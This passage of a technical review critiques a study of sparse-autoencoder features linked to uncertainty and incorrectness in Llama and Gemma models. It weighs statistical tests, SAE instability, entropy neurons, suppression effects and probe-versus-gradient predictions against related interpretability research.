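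This explanation fits the pure uncertainty features well. To become confounded, they have to pass the incorrectness comparison, and the median split adds many more confident errors. The split also widens the range of entropy within the confident group, so some of these features may pass the comparison because of the remaining differences in entropy.

This explanation fits the pure incorrectness features less well. They are reclassified as confounded when they pass the uncertainty comparison. The median split doubles the number of answers in that comparison but brings the average entropies of the two groups closer together. If entropy followed a bell curve and a feature's activation rose steadily with it, the test statistic would be about 11% smaller with the median split than with the quartile cut-offs. Some of these features may instead be most active at intermediate entropies, which the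 quartile cut-offs exclude.

These features moved into the confounded category, which suggests that chance isn't the main reason they first passed the incorrectness comparison. If it were, most of them would have failed it when retested on the larger groups.

A researcher could distinguish between these explanations by randomly sampling the median-split groups down to the sizes of the original ones. If the features still changed category, the added middle answers would be responsible rather than the larger sample.

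A more direct test of whether a feature tracks uncertainty more than error would compare the uncertain-correct and confident-incorrect groups. The difference between the two effects is (uncertain-correct − confident-correct) − (confident-incorrect − confident-correct), which reduces to uncertain-correct minus confident-incorrect because the reference group cancels. The test would therefore avoid both the shared reference and the reliance on a failed test. To show that a feature is pure, a researcher would also have to choose the smallest difference that matters and show that the second effect is smaller.

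### Dependence on the dictionary

Even a perfect statistical test would describe only the features of the SAE it was run on. Patel and colleagues accept that other SAEs could give different results, and they chose published, well-validated ones to reduce the risk. They found the same pattern in two models with separately trained SAEs, which makes it less likely that the pattern is peculiar to one SAE. But both models went through the same comparisons, so the agreement doesn't rule out faults in the classification itself.

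An SAE's features also depend on the amount of training text. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on different amounts of text and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, those trained on 50 million tokens reconstructed activations almost as well as the reference, but only 29% of their features closely matched a feature in the reference. At 5 million tokens, 2% did.

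Which features an SAE learns also depends on the random starting values of its training. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 that differed only in those values. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in 5% or fewer. SAEs with a separate threshold for each feature, the type used in Gemma Scope, had fewer unstable features (3% to 5%). Unstable features were active less often, and removing them had little effect on the model's predictions, so the features whose suppression has large effects are probably among the more reproducible ones.

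Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features of different SAEs cover much the same region of activation space but divide it up differently. A feature's category could therefore depend on the SAE. Suppose that, within such a region, one direction carries information about uncertainty and a perpendicular direction carries information about error. An SAE with a feature along each direction would have one pure uncertainty feature and one pure incorrectness feature. Another SAE trained on the same model might have features along the diagonals instead. One would become more active with both uncertainty and error, and would count as confounded. The other would become more active with uncertainty and less active with error, and would count as pure uncertainty.

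Rewording a question can also switch off rarely active features, as Huang and colleagues found in both GPT-2 and Gemma-2-9B. In the TopK SAEs they trained on Gemma, features active on 0.5% to 5% of inputs stayed active about two-thirds of the time when a text was paraphrased (0.672 with 16,384 features and 0.647 with 65,536). For GPT-2, the figure was 0.467 on texts they had set aside for a final check. GPT-2 features active on at least half of inputs almost always stayed active (0.956 or higher).

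This happens because the TopK rule keeps only a limited number of the highest-scoring features, so a slight change in wording can push a feature below the cut-off even if its own score hardly changes. In GPT-2, paraphrasing switched off 94.1% of the activations closest to the cut-off and 0.6% of those furthest from it.

These rates may not apply to the SAEs that Patel and colleagues used. Llama Scope and Gemma Scope both apply thresholds after training, so whether a feature is active doesn't depend on how strongly other features activate in the same way. Huang and colleagues also averaged activations over all the tokens in a text instead of using only the last one.

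Still, even a small amount of this instability could change which category a feature falls into. In the earlier example, a feature active on 3% of 176 confident errors was active on about five answers. If rewording switched it off on a third of them, three or four would remain, which is the number expected at the 2% rate for confident-correct answers. Patel and colleagues could measure the problem by rewording the MMLU questions, repeating the classification and counting how many features keep their category.

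## What uncertainty features do in the model

Patel and colleagues tested what pure uncertainty features do by suppressing them one at a time, up to five per layer. In Llama, suppressing a feature at layer 31 lowered accuracy the most, by 10.21 percentage points, and the surrounding layers also had some of the largest drops. In Gemma, the largest drop was 8.70 points, also from a feature in the late layers. They conclude that pure uncertainty features are "functionally essential".

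Another of their results complicates that conclusion. Of the 160 features they tested in Llama, 63 passed screening. Suppressing all 63 together barely changed accuracy but lowered mean entropy by 0.38 nats, from 0.824 to about 0.44.

### What "essential" can mean

Random variation can't explain a drop of 10.21 points, because the standard error of the change would be only about 0.5 points even if suppression switched a fifth of about 7,021 answers between right and wrong. But the worst feature is a poor guide to the rest, and Patel and colleagues don't give the average accuracy change for this category. Failing the screen also doesn't show that the other 97 features are essential, because a feature would fail if suppressing it caused a net loss of a single right answer or, under their general procedure, didn't lower entropy.

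Each model has at least one late-layer pure uncertainty feature whose suppression seriously reduces accuracy on MMLU. The category as a whole is not essential, since suppressing 63 of these features at once leaves Llama's accuracy about the same.

The fall in entropy is also weaker evidence than it seems that the uncertainty label means something, which is what Patel and colleagues use it to check. Their general procedure keeps only features whose individual suppression lowers entropy. If they followed it here, the selection would make suppressing the features together tend to lower entropy too.

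The feature that caused the worst drop, 10.21 points, is probably active on many questions, because suppressing a feature has no effect where it is inactive. Suppose suppression reduces every affected answer to a guess, with 25% accuracy. If Llama would otherwise get 62% of those questions right, which is its overall accuracy, the feature must be active on about 28% of all questions to cause that drop. If Llama would get only 40% right, as it might on uncertain questions, the feature must be active on about 68%. It could be active on fewer questions only if suppression made the answers worse than guesses.

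Removing a feature that is both common and strong may be disruptive whatever the feature represents. Patel and colleagues ran a control with random features, but only for comparison with the confounded category. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) describes a control for this disruption. For each set of features suppressed at the final token, the researchers also suppressed an equally large set with similar activation frequency and average strength. Suppressing the target features lowered accuracy more than suppressing the matched sets did in all 12 combinations of task and architecture. Without such a comparison at layer 31, the 10.21 points could partly reflect the disruption from removing any large component just before the output.

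### Sharpness or evidence

A feature that is more active when a model is uncertain could control how sharp the output probabilities are, flattening them without favouring any option. It could instead be part of the model's evidence about which answer is right, and be active because several answers are plausible.

A feature that only controls sharpness multiplies all four answer logits by the same factor. Suppressing it would lower entropy but could not change the top answer.

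Suppressing a feature that carries evidence for an answer has less predictable effects. Suppose the logits for A, B, C and D are 2, 1.6, 0 and 0, and a feature contributes 0.8 of A's logit. Suppressing it lowers A's logit to 1.2, so the answer switches to B and entropy rises from 1.08 to 1.17 nats. If the feature instead contributes 0.8 of B's logit, the answer stays A when the feature is suppressed, and entropy falls to 1.03 nats.

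| Under suppression | Sharpness control | Evidence about the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Top answer | Never changes | Can change, mostly on close questions |
| Accuracy | Stays the same | Falls or rises, depending on whether the feature favoured right or wrong options |
| Entropy | Falls | Falls or rises, depending on which option loses support |

Layer 31 is the last of Llama's 32 layers if the numbering starts at zero. In that case, the worst feature can't only sharpen or flatten the output distribution, because multiplying the final logits by a positive factor can't turn a right answer into a wrong one. The feature must also raise the logits of some letters relative to others.

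The 63 screened features are harder to interpret. Suppressing them lowers entropy while accuracy stays stable. This could happen because they control the sharpness of the output distribution, or because they support answers the model doesn't choose, like the feature that contributes to B. Accuracy would also stay the same if suppression turned 300 right answers wrong and 300 wrong answers right. Patel and colleagues don't report how many answers changed.

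### How entropy neurons control sharpness

Some components of language models come close to being pure sharpness controls. The best-studied are entropy neurons. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) examined them in models of up to 7 billion parameters. A neuron is a unit in one of the model's feed-forward layers, so unlike an SAE feature, it is part of the model. It adds a fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream.

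Entropy neurons are in the last layer, and they work as follows:

1. The neuron adds a large vector to the residual stream.
2. That vector points in a direction that the output matrix maps to almost nothing, so it has very little direct effect on any logit. In GPT-2 Small, about a dozen of the 768 dimensions of the residual stream are like this. Together they form the matrix's effective null space.
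3. The vector makes the residual stream longer. The model's final normalisation divides the stream by a measure of its size, so everything else in the stream shrinks.
4. The logits shrink together, the probabilities move closer to each other, and entropy rises.

As a toy example, suppose a residual stream has five entries. After normalisation, the first four become the logits for A to D, and the output matrix gives the fifth zero weight. Llama and Gemma normalise by dividing the entries by their root mean square. For (4, 2, 0, 0, 0) the root mean square is 2, so the logits are 2, 1, 0 and 0, and the entropy is 1.05 nats. If an entropy neuron adds 5 to the last entry, the root mean square rises to 3 and the logits shrink to 1.33, 0.67, 0 and 0. The probability of A falls from 0.61 to 0.49 and the entropy rises to 1.23 nats, but the order of the options stays the same.

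Stolfo and colleagues tested this account by replacing a neuron's activation with its average and measuring the change in the model's loss, its prediction error on the next token. They then repeated the test with the scale of the final normalisation held fixed, which leaves only the neuron's direct effect on the logits. Fixing the scale made no significant difference for 100 random neurons in GPT-2 Small. For six entropy neurons, the change in loss shrank substantially, in some cases to a small fraction of its original size.

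Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, tested the mechanism in another way, by fine-tuning GPT-2 models to work with a fixed scale in place of normalisation. Replacing the activations of GPT-2 Medium's top three entropy neurons with their averages increased the loss in the original model but had no effect in the altered one. The altered model was also overconfident, with a mean entropy of 2.53 compared with 2.86 in the original. Baroni and colleagues think this increase in confidence is too large to be caused only by the entropy neurons no longer working, so other parts of the model probably help regulate confidence too.

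In ordinary use, these neurons seem to keep the model from being overconfident. When Stolfo and colleagues capped the activation of one of the strongest in GPT-2 Small at its average, the loss fell slightly where the model had been right but rose sharply on some confident errors. They also gave the model 100-token passages followed by an exact repeat, where the next token is easy to predict. Capping the same neuron during the repeat lowered entropy by up to 70%. An entropy neuron can therefore be most useful when the model is confident, so high activation need not mean high output entropy. A search for components that are more active on uncertain answers, like the one by Patel and colleagues, could miss such a neuron.

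In practice, entropy neurons slightly favor some tokens over others. In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) gave models a false statement followed by the start of the same sentence, such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". They recorded whether the model repeated the statement, gave the answer it had learned in training or gave some other answer. Setting the entropy neurons of Llama-3-8B to their average values changed the type of answer on 0.5% of prompts, a larger share than for about 99% of random sets of neurons. Among prompts where the model had given some other answer, 6.2% switched to repeating the statement, compared with 0.2% for random sets. A change of scale in the last layer can't alter the top token, so these switches must come from the neurons' small direct effects on the logits.

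The replacement value mattered far more than the choice of neurons. When Tighidet and colleagues set the same neurons to unusually high values instead of their averages, the type of answer changed on 99.5% of prompts. Patel and colleagues always set features to zero. Zero is normal for a feature that is usually inactive, but it may be far from the usual values of a feature that is active on most questions. Setting the layer-31 feature to its average instead would show how much of the 10.21 points depends on using zero.

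Llama-3.1-8B, the model that Patel and colleagues used, also has candidate entropy neurons. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) took the quarter of last-layer neurons with the largest output vectors and picked the ten that affected all tokens most evenly. The selected neurons were largely the same in the base model and its fine-tuned versions, so Du and colleagues concluded that entropy neurons can't explain why the versions differ in confidence. They did not suppress the neurons, so the neurons' effect on this model's entropy is unknown. Selecting for large output vectors may also be wrong for Llama models, because Tighidet and colleagues found that the neurons closest to the null space in Llama-3-8B had unusually small ones.

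### SAE features in the null space

SAEs trained on the residual stream can pick up the same mechanism. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied dense features, which they define as those active on more than 10% of tokens. Some researchers had suspected that these were artefacts of SAE training. Sun and colleagues removed the directions of the dense features from the activations of Gemma 2 2B and trained a new SAE on what was left. It learned far fewer dense features than SAEs trained on the full activations, or on activations from which they had removed the directions of an equal number of non-dense features. The density therefore seems to come from the model rather than from SAE training.

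At layer 25, the model's last, 99.6% of features had less than 20% of their encoder vector in the ten directions that affect the logits least. The remaining features, about 65 of the dictionary's 16,384, were aligned with this null space. Three-quarters of them were dense, and those dense features made up 40% of all dense features in the layer.

Sun and colleagues then removed the directions of the features most strongly aligned with the null space from the residual stream, one at a time, and compared the changes in entropy with those for 50 random features. Removing some of the aligned features changed entropy much more than removing random ones, and feature 14325 had by far the largest effect. Holding the scale of the final normalisation fixed greatly reduced that effect, as it had for entropy neurons. Removing other aligned features barely changed entropy, so lying in the null space is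 not enough for a feature to control sharpness.

Feature 14325 and another feature have nearly opposite directions, and their combined activation correlates strongly with output entropy. Dense features often form such pairs, with each feature covering one side of the same line through activation space. If one side corresponded to high entropy and the other to low, Patel and colleagues would keep only the high-entropy feature, because they require features to be more active on uncertain answers. Suppressing that feature would not suppress its partner.

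A null-space feature like this in Llama or Gemma-2-9B would probably have a large effect size and rank near the top of its layer. It could well be among the screened features that lowered entropy when suppressed together. It would not explain the damage from the worst feature, because it has almost no way to change the answer.

Sun and colleagues also found 114 features at layer 25 that promote or suppress tokens beginning with a particular letter, and 21 of them are dense. One promotes tokens such as "C" and "CC", and another promotes "D" and "DD". On a multiple-choice question, a feature like these would directly raise the logit of one answer letter, and suppressing it would shift answers towards the others. If the feature happened to be more active on uncertain answers, it would count as a pure uncertainty feature and suppressing it would lower accuracy, even though it represented neither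 uncertainty nor knowledge of the subject. The Llama feature whose suppression lowers accuracy most could be of this type, but Patel and colleagues do not report which tokens it promotes.

### Competing features

There is also some evidence that uncertainty arises from competition between answers. Harshavardhan (2026), in *Feature Rivalry in Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, looked for pairs of SAE features in Gemma-2-2B that tend not to be active together. Harshavardhan sampled 20 answers per question for short factual questions from PopQA, then compared 200 questions whose answers varied widely with 200 whose answers mostly agreed. Negative correlations between features were significantly stronger for the questions with varied answers at layers 0 and 12, but not at the other 11 layers tested.

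The p-values (5.3 × 10⁻²⁶ at layer 0 and 5.8 × 10⁻⁵ at layer 12) overstate the evidence because the feature pairs behind them are far from independent. Up to 300 features form about 45,000 pairs, all measured on the same 200 questions. A difference at the first layer may also reflect the wording of the questions more than competition between answers.

To test for a causal effect, Harshavardhan took the 20 strongest pairs at layer 10 and added the difference between the two features' directions to the activation. At the lowest strength, this changed the output on 20% of uncertain questions, compared with 14% for a random direction. The feature difference had the larger effect for 15 of the 20 pairs. If the pairs were independent, a result at least that strong would happen by chance about 2% of the time. A random direction is a weak comparison, though, because the model may respond more to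 the difference between any two feature directions than to a random direction. The experiment also counted any change in the output, without checking whether the two features represented competing answers.

If uncertainty depends on pairs of competing features, testing them one at a time could be misleading. Suppressing one feature would favour the other, which could raise accuracy on some questions and lower it on others, with little effect on the average.

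### Confidence and the choice to abstain

A model's uncertainty can also affect what it does, apart from which answer it ranks first. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* tests this by adding a fifth option, abstaining, to four-option factual questions. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of 1,000 questions. Its confidence in its chosen answer, measured beforehand without the fifth option, predicted abstention far better than question difficulty did. GPT-4o was as likely to abstain as to answer when its calibrated confidence was about 77%.

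Researchers tested whether changing Gemma 3 27B's activations changes how often it abstains. From questions the model had answered correctly, they chose 25 on which its best answer was far more probable than abstaining and 25 on which the gap was small. They averaged the activations over each set, then added or subtracted the difference between the two averages while the model answered other questions. The model abstained on 28.2% of questions without intervention, 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence.

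The intervention made the model answer many more questions, but its accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 59.2% to 53.7% between the two extremes. Right answers rose from about 20% to 50% of all questions, and wrong ones from about 14% to 43%.

The researchers attribute 67.1% of the effect on abstention to a shift in confidence from the abstain option to the real options, and 26.2% to a change in how the model turns confidence into a choice. The first figure is partly circular because they built the direction from the gap between the best answer and the abstain option. Adding the direction should therefore lower the probability of abstaining, which is also part of their measure of shifted confidence. The predictions for GPT-4o avoid this problem because the confidence measure came from a prompt with no abstain option, but they are correlational.

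Abstention also seems to depend on confidence and not on separate information about correctness. In Gemma 3 27B, after the researchers controlled for answer probabilities and the model's stated confidence, the remaining correctness signal in the activations predicted abstention no better than chance (AUROC 0.51).

### Tests of the pure uncertainty features

Nobody has tested whether the pure uncertainty features that Patel and colleagues found are sharpness controls, evidence about the answer, or a mixture of both. The studies of entropy neurons and null-space features show that sharpness controls exist, but mostly in other models and on ordinary text. Nobody has compared the direction that changes abstention in Gemma 3 27B with SAE features either.

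Features at the last layer would be the easiest to check. Multiplying a feature's direction by the output matrix, after accounting for the normalisation's fixed weights, gives its direct effect on each answer letter. Nearly equal effects on all four letters would suggest that the feature controls how sharp the answer distribution is, while unequal effects would suggest that it pushes the model towards particular letters. This check isn't enough at earlier layers, because later layers can transform what the feature adds.

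For those layers, a researcher could suppress the feature twice, once normally and once with the final normalisation scale fixed at its original value. If the change in entropy mostly disappeared the second time, the feature would be acting through the same mechanism as entropy neurons. The researcher could also count how many top answers changed and record which letters replaced them. This would show whether accuracy stayed stable for the 63 screened features because Llama gave the same answers or because its gains and losses cancelled out.

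## Incorrectness features and what a null effect means

Patel and colleagues describe pure incorrectness features as "functionally inert", because suppressing them one at a time barely changed accuracy or entropy.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Features tested | 137 | 195 |
| Features with little or no effect on accuracy | 68% (near-zero change) | 42% (no change) |
| Mean change in accuracy | −0.03 points | −0.01 points |
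| Mean change in entropy | +0.001 nats | +0.0003 nats |

One answer in 7,021 equals 0.014 percentage points. Suppressing the average pure incorrectness feature therefore reduced Llama's correct answers by about two and Gemma's by less than one, while suppressing the most damaging pure uncertainty feature reduced Llama's by about 717. If pure incorrectness features caused errors, suppressing them should have raised accuracy, but on average it didn't.

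Individual features may differ from these averages. In Llama, 32% of the features, or about 44, changed accuracy by more than a near-zero amount. If the other 93 had no effect, each of these 44 reduced the number of right answers by six or seven on average. In Gemma, more than half of the features changed accuracy. Patel and colleagues don't give the range, so some features could have had larger effects in opposite directions that cancelled out in the mean.

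For each layer, they also trained a logistic regression, a simple classifier, to predict correctness from the strengths of these features. Every classifier performed near chance on the validation half, and they concluded that the features carry only "faint correlational traces" of error.

This test is harder than the one the features had already passed, which covered only confident answers. The classifier had to separate right from wrong among all answers, and most wrong answers are probably not confident. Suppose a feature is active on 20% of 176 confident errors and on 5% of all other answers. Within the confident quarter, its Cohen's d is 0.62, which is high for this category. Over all 7,021 questions, the feature's AUROC is only 0.505 for a model that gets 62% of them right. Testing the classifier on confident answers alone would be fairer.

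### How a real effect could go unnoticed

A rare feature can have a clear effect on the few questions where it is active and still barely change the average over all questions. If a feature is active on 1% of the 7,021 questions, a mean entropy change of 0.001 nats over all of them averages 0.1 nats on the questions where it is active. Patel and colleagues don't report how often the features are active.

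Confident errors are also hard to reverse. In the earlier example, the model puts 0.97 on Sydney as the capital of Australia and 0.01 on each of the other options, so Sydney's logit is 4.6 above the others. If a feature contributes 1 to that lead, suppressing it lowers the probability of Sydney to 0.92 and raises the entropy from 0.17 to 0.36 nats, but the answer is still Sydney, so accuracy doesn't change. The difference between the logits of the right letter and the chosen one would be a more sensitive measure.

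Gains and losses can also cancel out, as they might for the screened uncertainty features. Correcting 10 answers and spoiling 12 lowers accuracy by 0.03 points, the same as spoiling two and correcting none.

### Three explanations

There are at least three ways to explain the null result:

1. **False positives.** The features have no real connection to error and passed the incorrectness comparison by chance.
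2. **Unused traces.** The features are more active on confident errors, but later layers make no use of them.
3. **A weak test.** The features do affect answers, but zeroing one of them at the last token is too small a change. Other features may carry the same information, or the feature may have its effect at earlier tokens.

They predict different results in further experiments:

| Experiment | False positives | Unused traces | Weak test |
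|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the incorrectness comparison on new questions | Difference disappears | Difference remains | Difference remains |
| Suppress many of the features together, at every token | Same effect as random features | Little or no effect | Larger effect than random features |

Patel and colleagues don't report either experiment for this category. They suppressed sets of features together only for the other two categories. Their random control also suppresses a set of features together, matched to the confounded features, so it doesn't show how often suppressing a single random feature leaves accuracy unchanged.

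The near-chance predictions fit the first explanation, as does the earlier calculation that chance alone could produce as many features as Llama has. The median split is evidence against it, because most of the features that lost their label became confounded, which means they still passed the incorrectness comparison.

Patel and colleagues prefer the second explanation, calling the lack of effect "intrinsic" because the quartile cut-offs pick out the clearest incorrectness features. This reason addresses the choice of cut-offs but not the third explanation, because a feature can be clearly distinct and still have an effect that zeroing doesn't reveal. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that the features may matter in other tasks or under other interventions.

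The evidence on the third explanation comes from other features. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* describes a task in which the prompt assigns arbitrary labels to sets of words and Gemma-2-2B has to give the right label. Suppressing nine features together at the last token lowered accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while suppressing matched random sets lowered it to 93.6% on average. A few features at that position can therefore have a large effect on accuracy. But each of the nine was active on at least 90% of the prompts, and pure incorrectness features may be active on far fewer.

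Some of Llama's 255 features are probably false positives. The rest may be unused, or the tests may have been too weak to reveal what they do. The evidence supports only the claim that zeroing one of these features at the last token usually has little effect on how many MMLU questions the model gets right.

### Why activity does not determine effect

Patel and colleagues found the features by observing when they are active, then intervened on them. Observational and interventional evidence often disagree. Guo and colleagues constructed two models that match on every observed prompt but respond differently to the same intervention, which proves that observational evidence doesn't generally determine the results of interventions.

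For example, suppose an activation has two entries that are equal on every observed prompt: (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3). One model outputs the first entry and another outputs the second, so both output 1, 2 and 3. A feature with direction (0, 1) has strengths of 1, 2 and 3, so it correlates perfectly with the output of both models. Suppressing it changes (3, 3) to (3, 0). The first model still outputs 3, but the second now outputs 0. No correlation, rank test or probe based on the observed prompts could have predicted whether suppressing the feature would change a model's output.

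The general proof uses a direction in which the observed activations don't vary. It adds a term to the model's output that depends only on how far an activation has moved in that direction. The term is zero on every observed prompt, so all the observational statistics stay the same. But an edit that moves the activation in that direction can now have an effect of any size, positive or negative.

This strict version requires a direction along which the activations don't vary at all. Guo and colleagues compared prompts in groups of at most eleven, so the activations within a group can vary in at most ten directions out of thousands. The discovery half of MMLU has more questions (7,021) than Llama's activation has entries (4,096), so it may leave no such direction. The practical problem remains, because Patel and colleagues test one feature at a time, which can't separate a feature's effect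 from the effects of whatever tends to be active with it.

With access to the model's weights, a researcher can calculate the likely effect instead of inferring it. The gradient, g, gives the change in the output per small change in each entry of the activation. One backward pass, the calculation that also drives training, produces it for every entry at once. The predicted effect of suppressing feature i at one token is

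−zᵢ (dᵢ · g)

where zᵢ is the feature's strength and dᵢ its direction. If the feature is active at several tokens, the predictions add up. In the example, the gradient is (1, 0) for the first model and (0, 1) for the second. At (3, 3), the predicted effects are 0 and −3, and both are right.

Guo and colleagues tested this on GPT-2, two sizes of Gemma 2 and Llama-3.1-8B, with tasks such as recalling capitals and subtracting two-digit numbers. They suppressed single features and measured the change in the log-probability of the answer. Among features with a nonzero effect, the gradient correctly predicted the direction of the change in 91% to 97% of cases, depending on the model. A probe, which is a linear fit of the output to the feature's activity, correctly predicted the direction in only 17% to 35%.

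The probe's score is lower than the 50% expected from a coin flip, partly because Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of zero as wrong. The probe read only the last token, so it predicted no effect for any feature that was never active there. For about a third of the features they examined in GPT-2 and the Gemma models, the gradient predicted an effect but the probe predicted none or almost none. Nearly all of these features were inactive at the last token. Only one of 23 features in Llama fit this pattern.

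Suppressing pure incorrectness features only at the last token could miss effects at earlier tokens. Guo and colleagues suppressed features at every token except the first, whereas Patel and colleagues changed features only at the last token.

The size of the effect also depends on how the features are selected. Guo and colleagues used different criteria to choose sets of up to ten features per task, then suppressed each set on new prompts. In every combination of model and task, sets chosen by gradient had larger average effects than sets chosen by rank tests. The Mann-Whitney test is a rank test, so a search that relies on it will tend to miss the features with the largest effects. Suppressing the features it finds will therefore probably have small effects, even when those features track the label.

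Gradients could also help to separate the second and third explanations. A researcher could take the right letter's logit minus the chosen letter's logit as the output and calculate the gradient on each confident error. Predicted effects close to zero at every token would suggest that later layers don't use the feature. Small effects that consistently favour the wrong letter would suggest that the feature contributes to errors, but too weakly for zeroing it alone to reverse them. Gradients are reliable only for limited changes. When Guo and colleagues added a feature's direction at its maximum observed strength, the gradient almost always predicted the sign of the effect correctly, but at five times that strength its predictions were badly off for most features. Zeroing a feature changes it by no more than its own strength, so it should fall within the reliable range.

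### Effects that differ between prompts

A gradient describes one prompt at a time, and the same feature can have different effects on different prompts. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* measures this variation by removing a feature from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B in many contexts and recording how the logits of all tokens change. If a feature always has the same kind of effect, the logit changes point in roughly the same direction across contexts.

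Features rarely had a single consistent direction of effect. The researchers first examined 239 features, across three types of SAE, that are active when the model copies or looks up something in the prompt. Only three of them had such a direction. They then examined features that help determine which country the model assigns to a city. Of the 10,632 with enough data, 25 (0.2%) had a single consistent direction, although between 14% and 36%, depending on the SAE, had effects with some simpler structure, usually spread over several directions.

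A copying feature favours a different token whenever the text to be copied changes, so its effects average out across prompts even though it matters on each one. The same could happen on multiple-choice questions, where the right letter varies. A feature might favour B on one question and D on another, so suppressing it would correct some answers and make others wrong.

Null effects may also be common among SAE features generally. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs on three models, including Gemma-2-9B, and measured how much amplifying a single feature changed the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. The change was close to zero for most features. Amplifying a feature differs from zeroing it, so null effects may not be equally common under zeroing, but a random sample of active features might have about as little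 effect as the pure incorrectness features.

Features with a clear meaning are only slightly more likely to be effective for steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by adding feature directions. When Wang and colleagues compared pairs of SAEs, the one with more interpretable features was better for steering in about 65% of pairs. Choosing the features that most changed the token probabilities improved steering scores by an average of 52.5% over the best earlier selection method. Among features chosen this way, interpretability no longer predicted steering performance.

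### Features for known and unknown names

Some features linked to likely errors do have large effects. Ferrando and colleagues looked for features that indicate whether a model knows facts about a person, film, city or song. They counted a name as known if the model gave at least two facts about it correctly, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They ranked features by how much more often each was active on one group than the other at the last token of the name. The best features separated known from unknown names for all four kinds of name and came from the middle layers. One is active on "Wilson Brown", an invented player, and another on "LeBron James".

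To test the features' effects, Ferrando and colleagues asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown names of each kind. Adding the unknown-name feature's direction made the model refuse to answer almost every time. Adding the known-name direction slightly reduced refusals, and in one example the model gave an invented player a date of birth. The effects were similar but weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

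The additions were about twice the length of the activation itself, so they show what the direction can do, but not what the feature does at its usual strength. In a second experiment, which is closer to suppression, Ferrando and colleagues altered the weights so that no layer could add anything in the unknown-name direction. Refusals fell sharply, so the model seems to rely on this direction when it refuses.

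Removing the direction changes whether the model answers but doesn't supply the missing facts, so the model will probably invent an answer instead of refusing. Patel and colleagues gave the model no option to refuse and measured only which of four letters it ranked first. A feature that affects refusal could therefore pass their incorrectness comparison and still appear to have no effect.

These features might also change the answer. Adding the unknown-name direction reduced the attention that later parts of the model give to the name, including the parts that retrieve facts about it. This happened even for known names, so a mistaken "unknown" signal could stop the model from recalling a fact it has learned.

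The feature that Ferrando and colleagues found by comparing right and wrong answers is not a counterexample to the inertness result. It looks more like an uncertainty feature than an incorrectness feature, because they were looking for signs of uncertainty that precede errors, and the tokens whose logits the feature raises most relate to not knowing. They also used the feature only to predict errors, not to correct them.

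### Features for right and wrong code

Tahimic and Cheng studied Python programs written by Gemma-2-2B and intervened on features linked to right and wrong answers. They chose one set of features for prediction and another for steering.

They call their best error-predicting feature reliable because its F1 score is 0.821. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged programs that are wrong) with recall (the share of wrong programs that the feature flags). But about 70% of the programs are wrong, so flagging every program would give a precision of 0.70, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.82. The feature is no better than flagging every program by F1, which is consistent with its AUROC of about 0.6.

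The steering experiment used the feature that was active more often on right programs than on wrong ones by the widest margin. Adding its direction corrected 4.04% of the wrong programs but broke 14.66% of the right ones. Out of every 1,000 programs, it would correct about 28 and break about 44, so the model would do worse overall.

Tahimic and Cheng then removed directions from the weights, as Ferrando and colleagues had done:

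| Direction removed | Result | Result for a control feature |
|---|---|---|
| Linked to right programs | 83.6% of right programs spoiled | 19.0% |
| Linked to wrong programs | 2.2% of wrong programs corrected | 5.5% |

These results are weak evidence that features linked to error are inert and features linked to correctness are essential. Without the "right" direction, the model often wrote only comments or nothing at all, so the direction may be needed for writing any code rather than for writing correct code. The "wrong" feature mainly raises the logits of tokens for "eight", and strengthening it made the model repeat the digit 8. Tahimic and Cheng conclude that they had failed to find an effective feature for wrong code. The single control feature is also a poor match for the other two, because it came from layer 1 and they came from layers 16 and 25.

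The search by Patel and colleagues leaves out features that are most active on right answers, and some of these features may help the model get them right.

### Detecting errors without correcting them

Other studies use probes, which can detect errors much better than single features because they combine information from the whole activation. But changing the activation along the probe's direction often fails to correct the errors.

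In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) tested seven models with 117 million to 7 billion parameters on 500 trivia questions. The best probe for each model predicted errors with an AUROC between 0.58 and 0.73. They then added or subtracted the difference between the average activations for right and wrong answers, at six strengths, but this did not correct any wrong answers in any model.

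Roy and colleagues suggest that the direction may only correlate with errors, or that a single fixed change at one layer and one token may be the wrong kind of intervention. A rate of exactly zero could also mean that the steering hardly altered the answers. Each model got at least 170 questions wrong, and even arbitrary changes to its answers would probably correct a few of them. Roy and colleagues don't report how many answers changed.

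Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, compared several interventions on the same errors. They gave Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct 400 descriptions and messages from patients, of which 144 involved a medical hazard. The model recognised only 65 of the hazards, but a probe on its activations separated hazards from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982.

That figure probably overstates how much information about hazards the model encodes. Doctors wrote 132 of the 144 hazards for the study, whereas 188 of the 256 harmless cases were real patient messages. A probe that detected only whether a doctor had written the text would reach an AUROC of 0.83.

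Basu and colleagues trained an SAE on the same cases and found 3,695 features linked to hazards after correcting for multiple tests. Setting the top 20 to their average strength on recognised hazards changed none of the model's verdicts on the 144 hazards. Neither did doubling that strength or using random features instead. This is weak evidence that the features don't matter, because the SAE was trained on text from only 400 cases. Also, about 1,455 of its features were active at each token, compared with about 50 in Llama Scope, so 20 features would account for very little of the activation.

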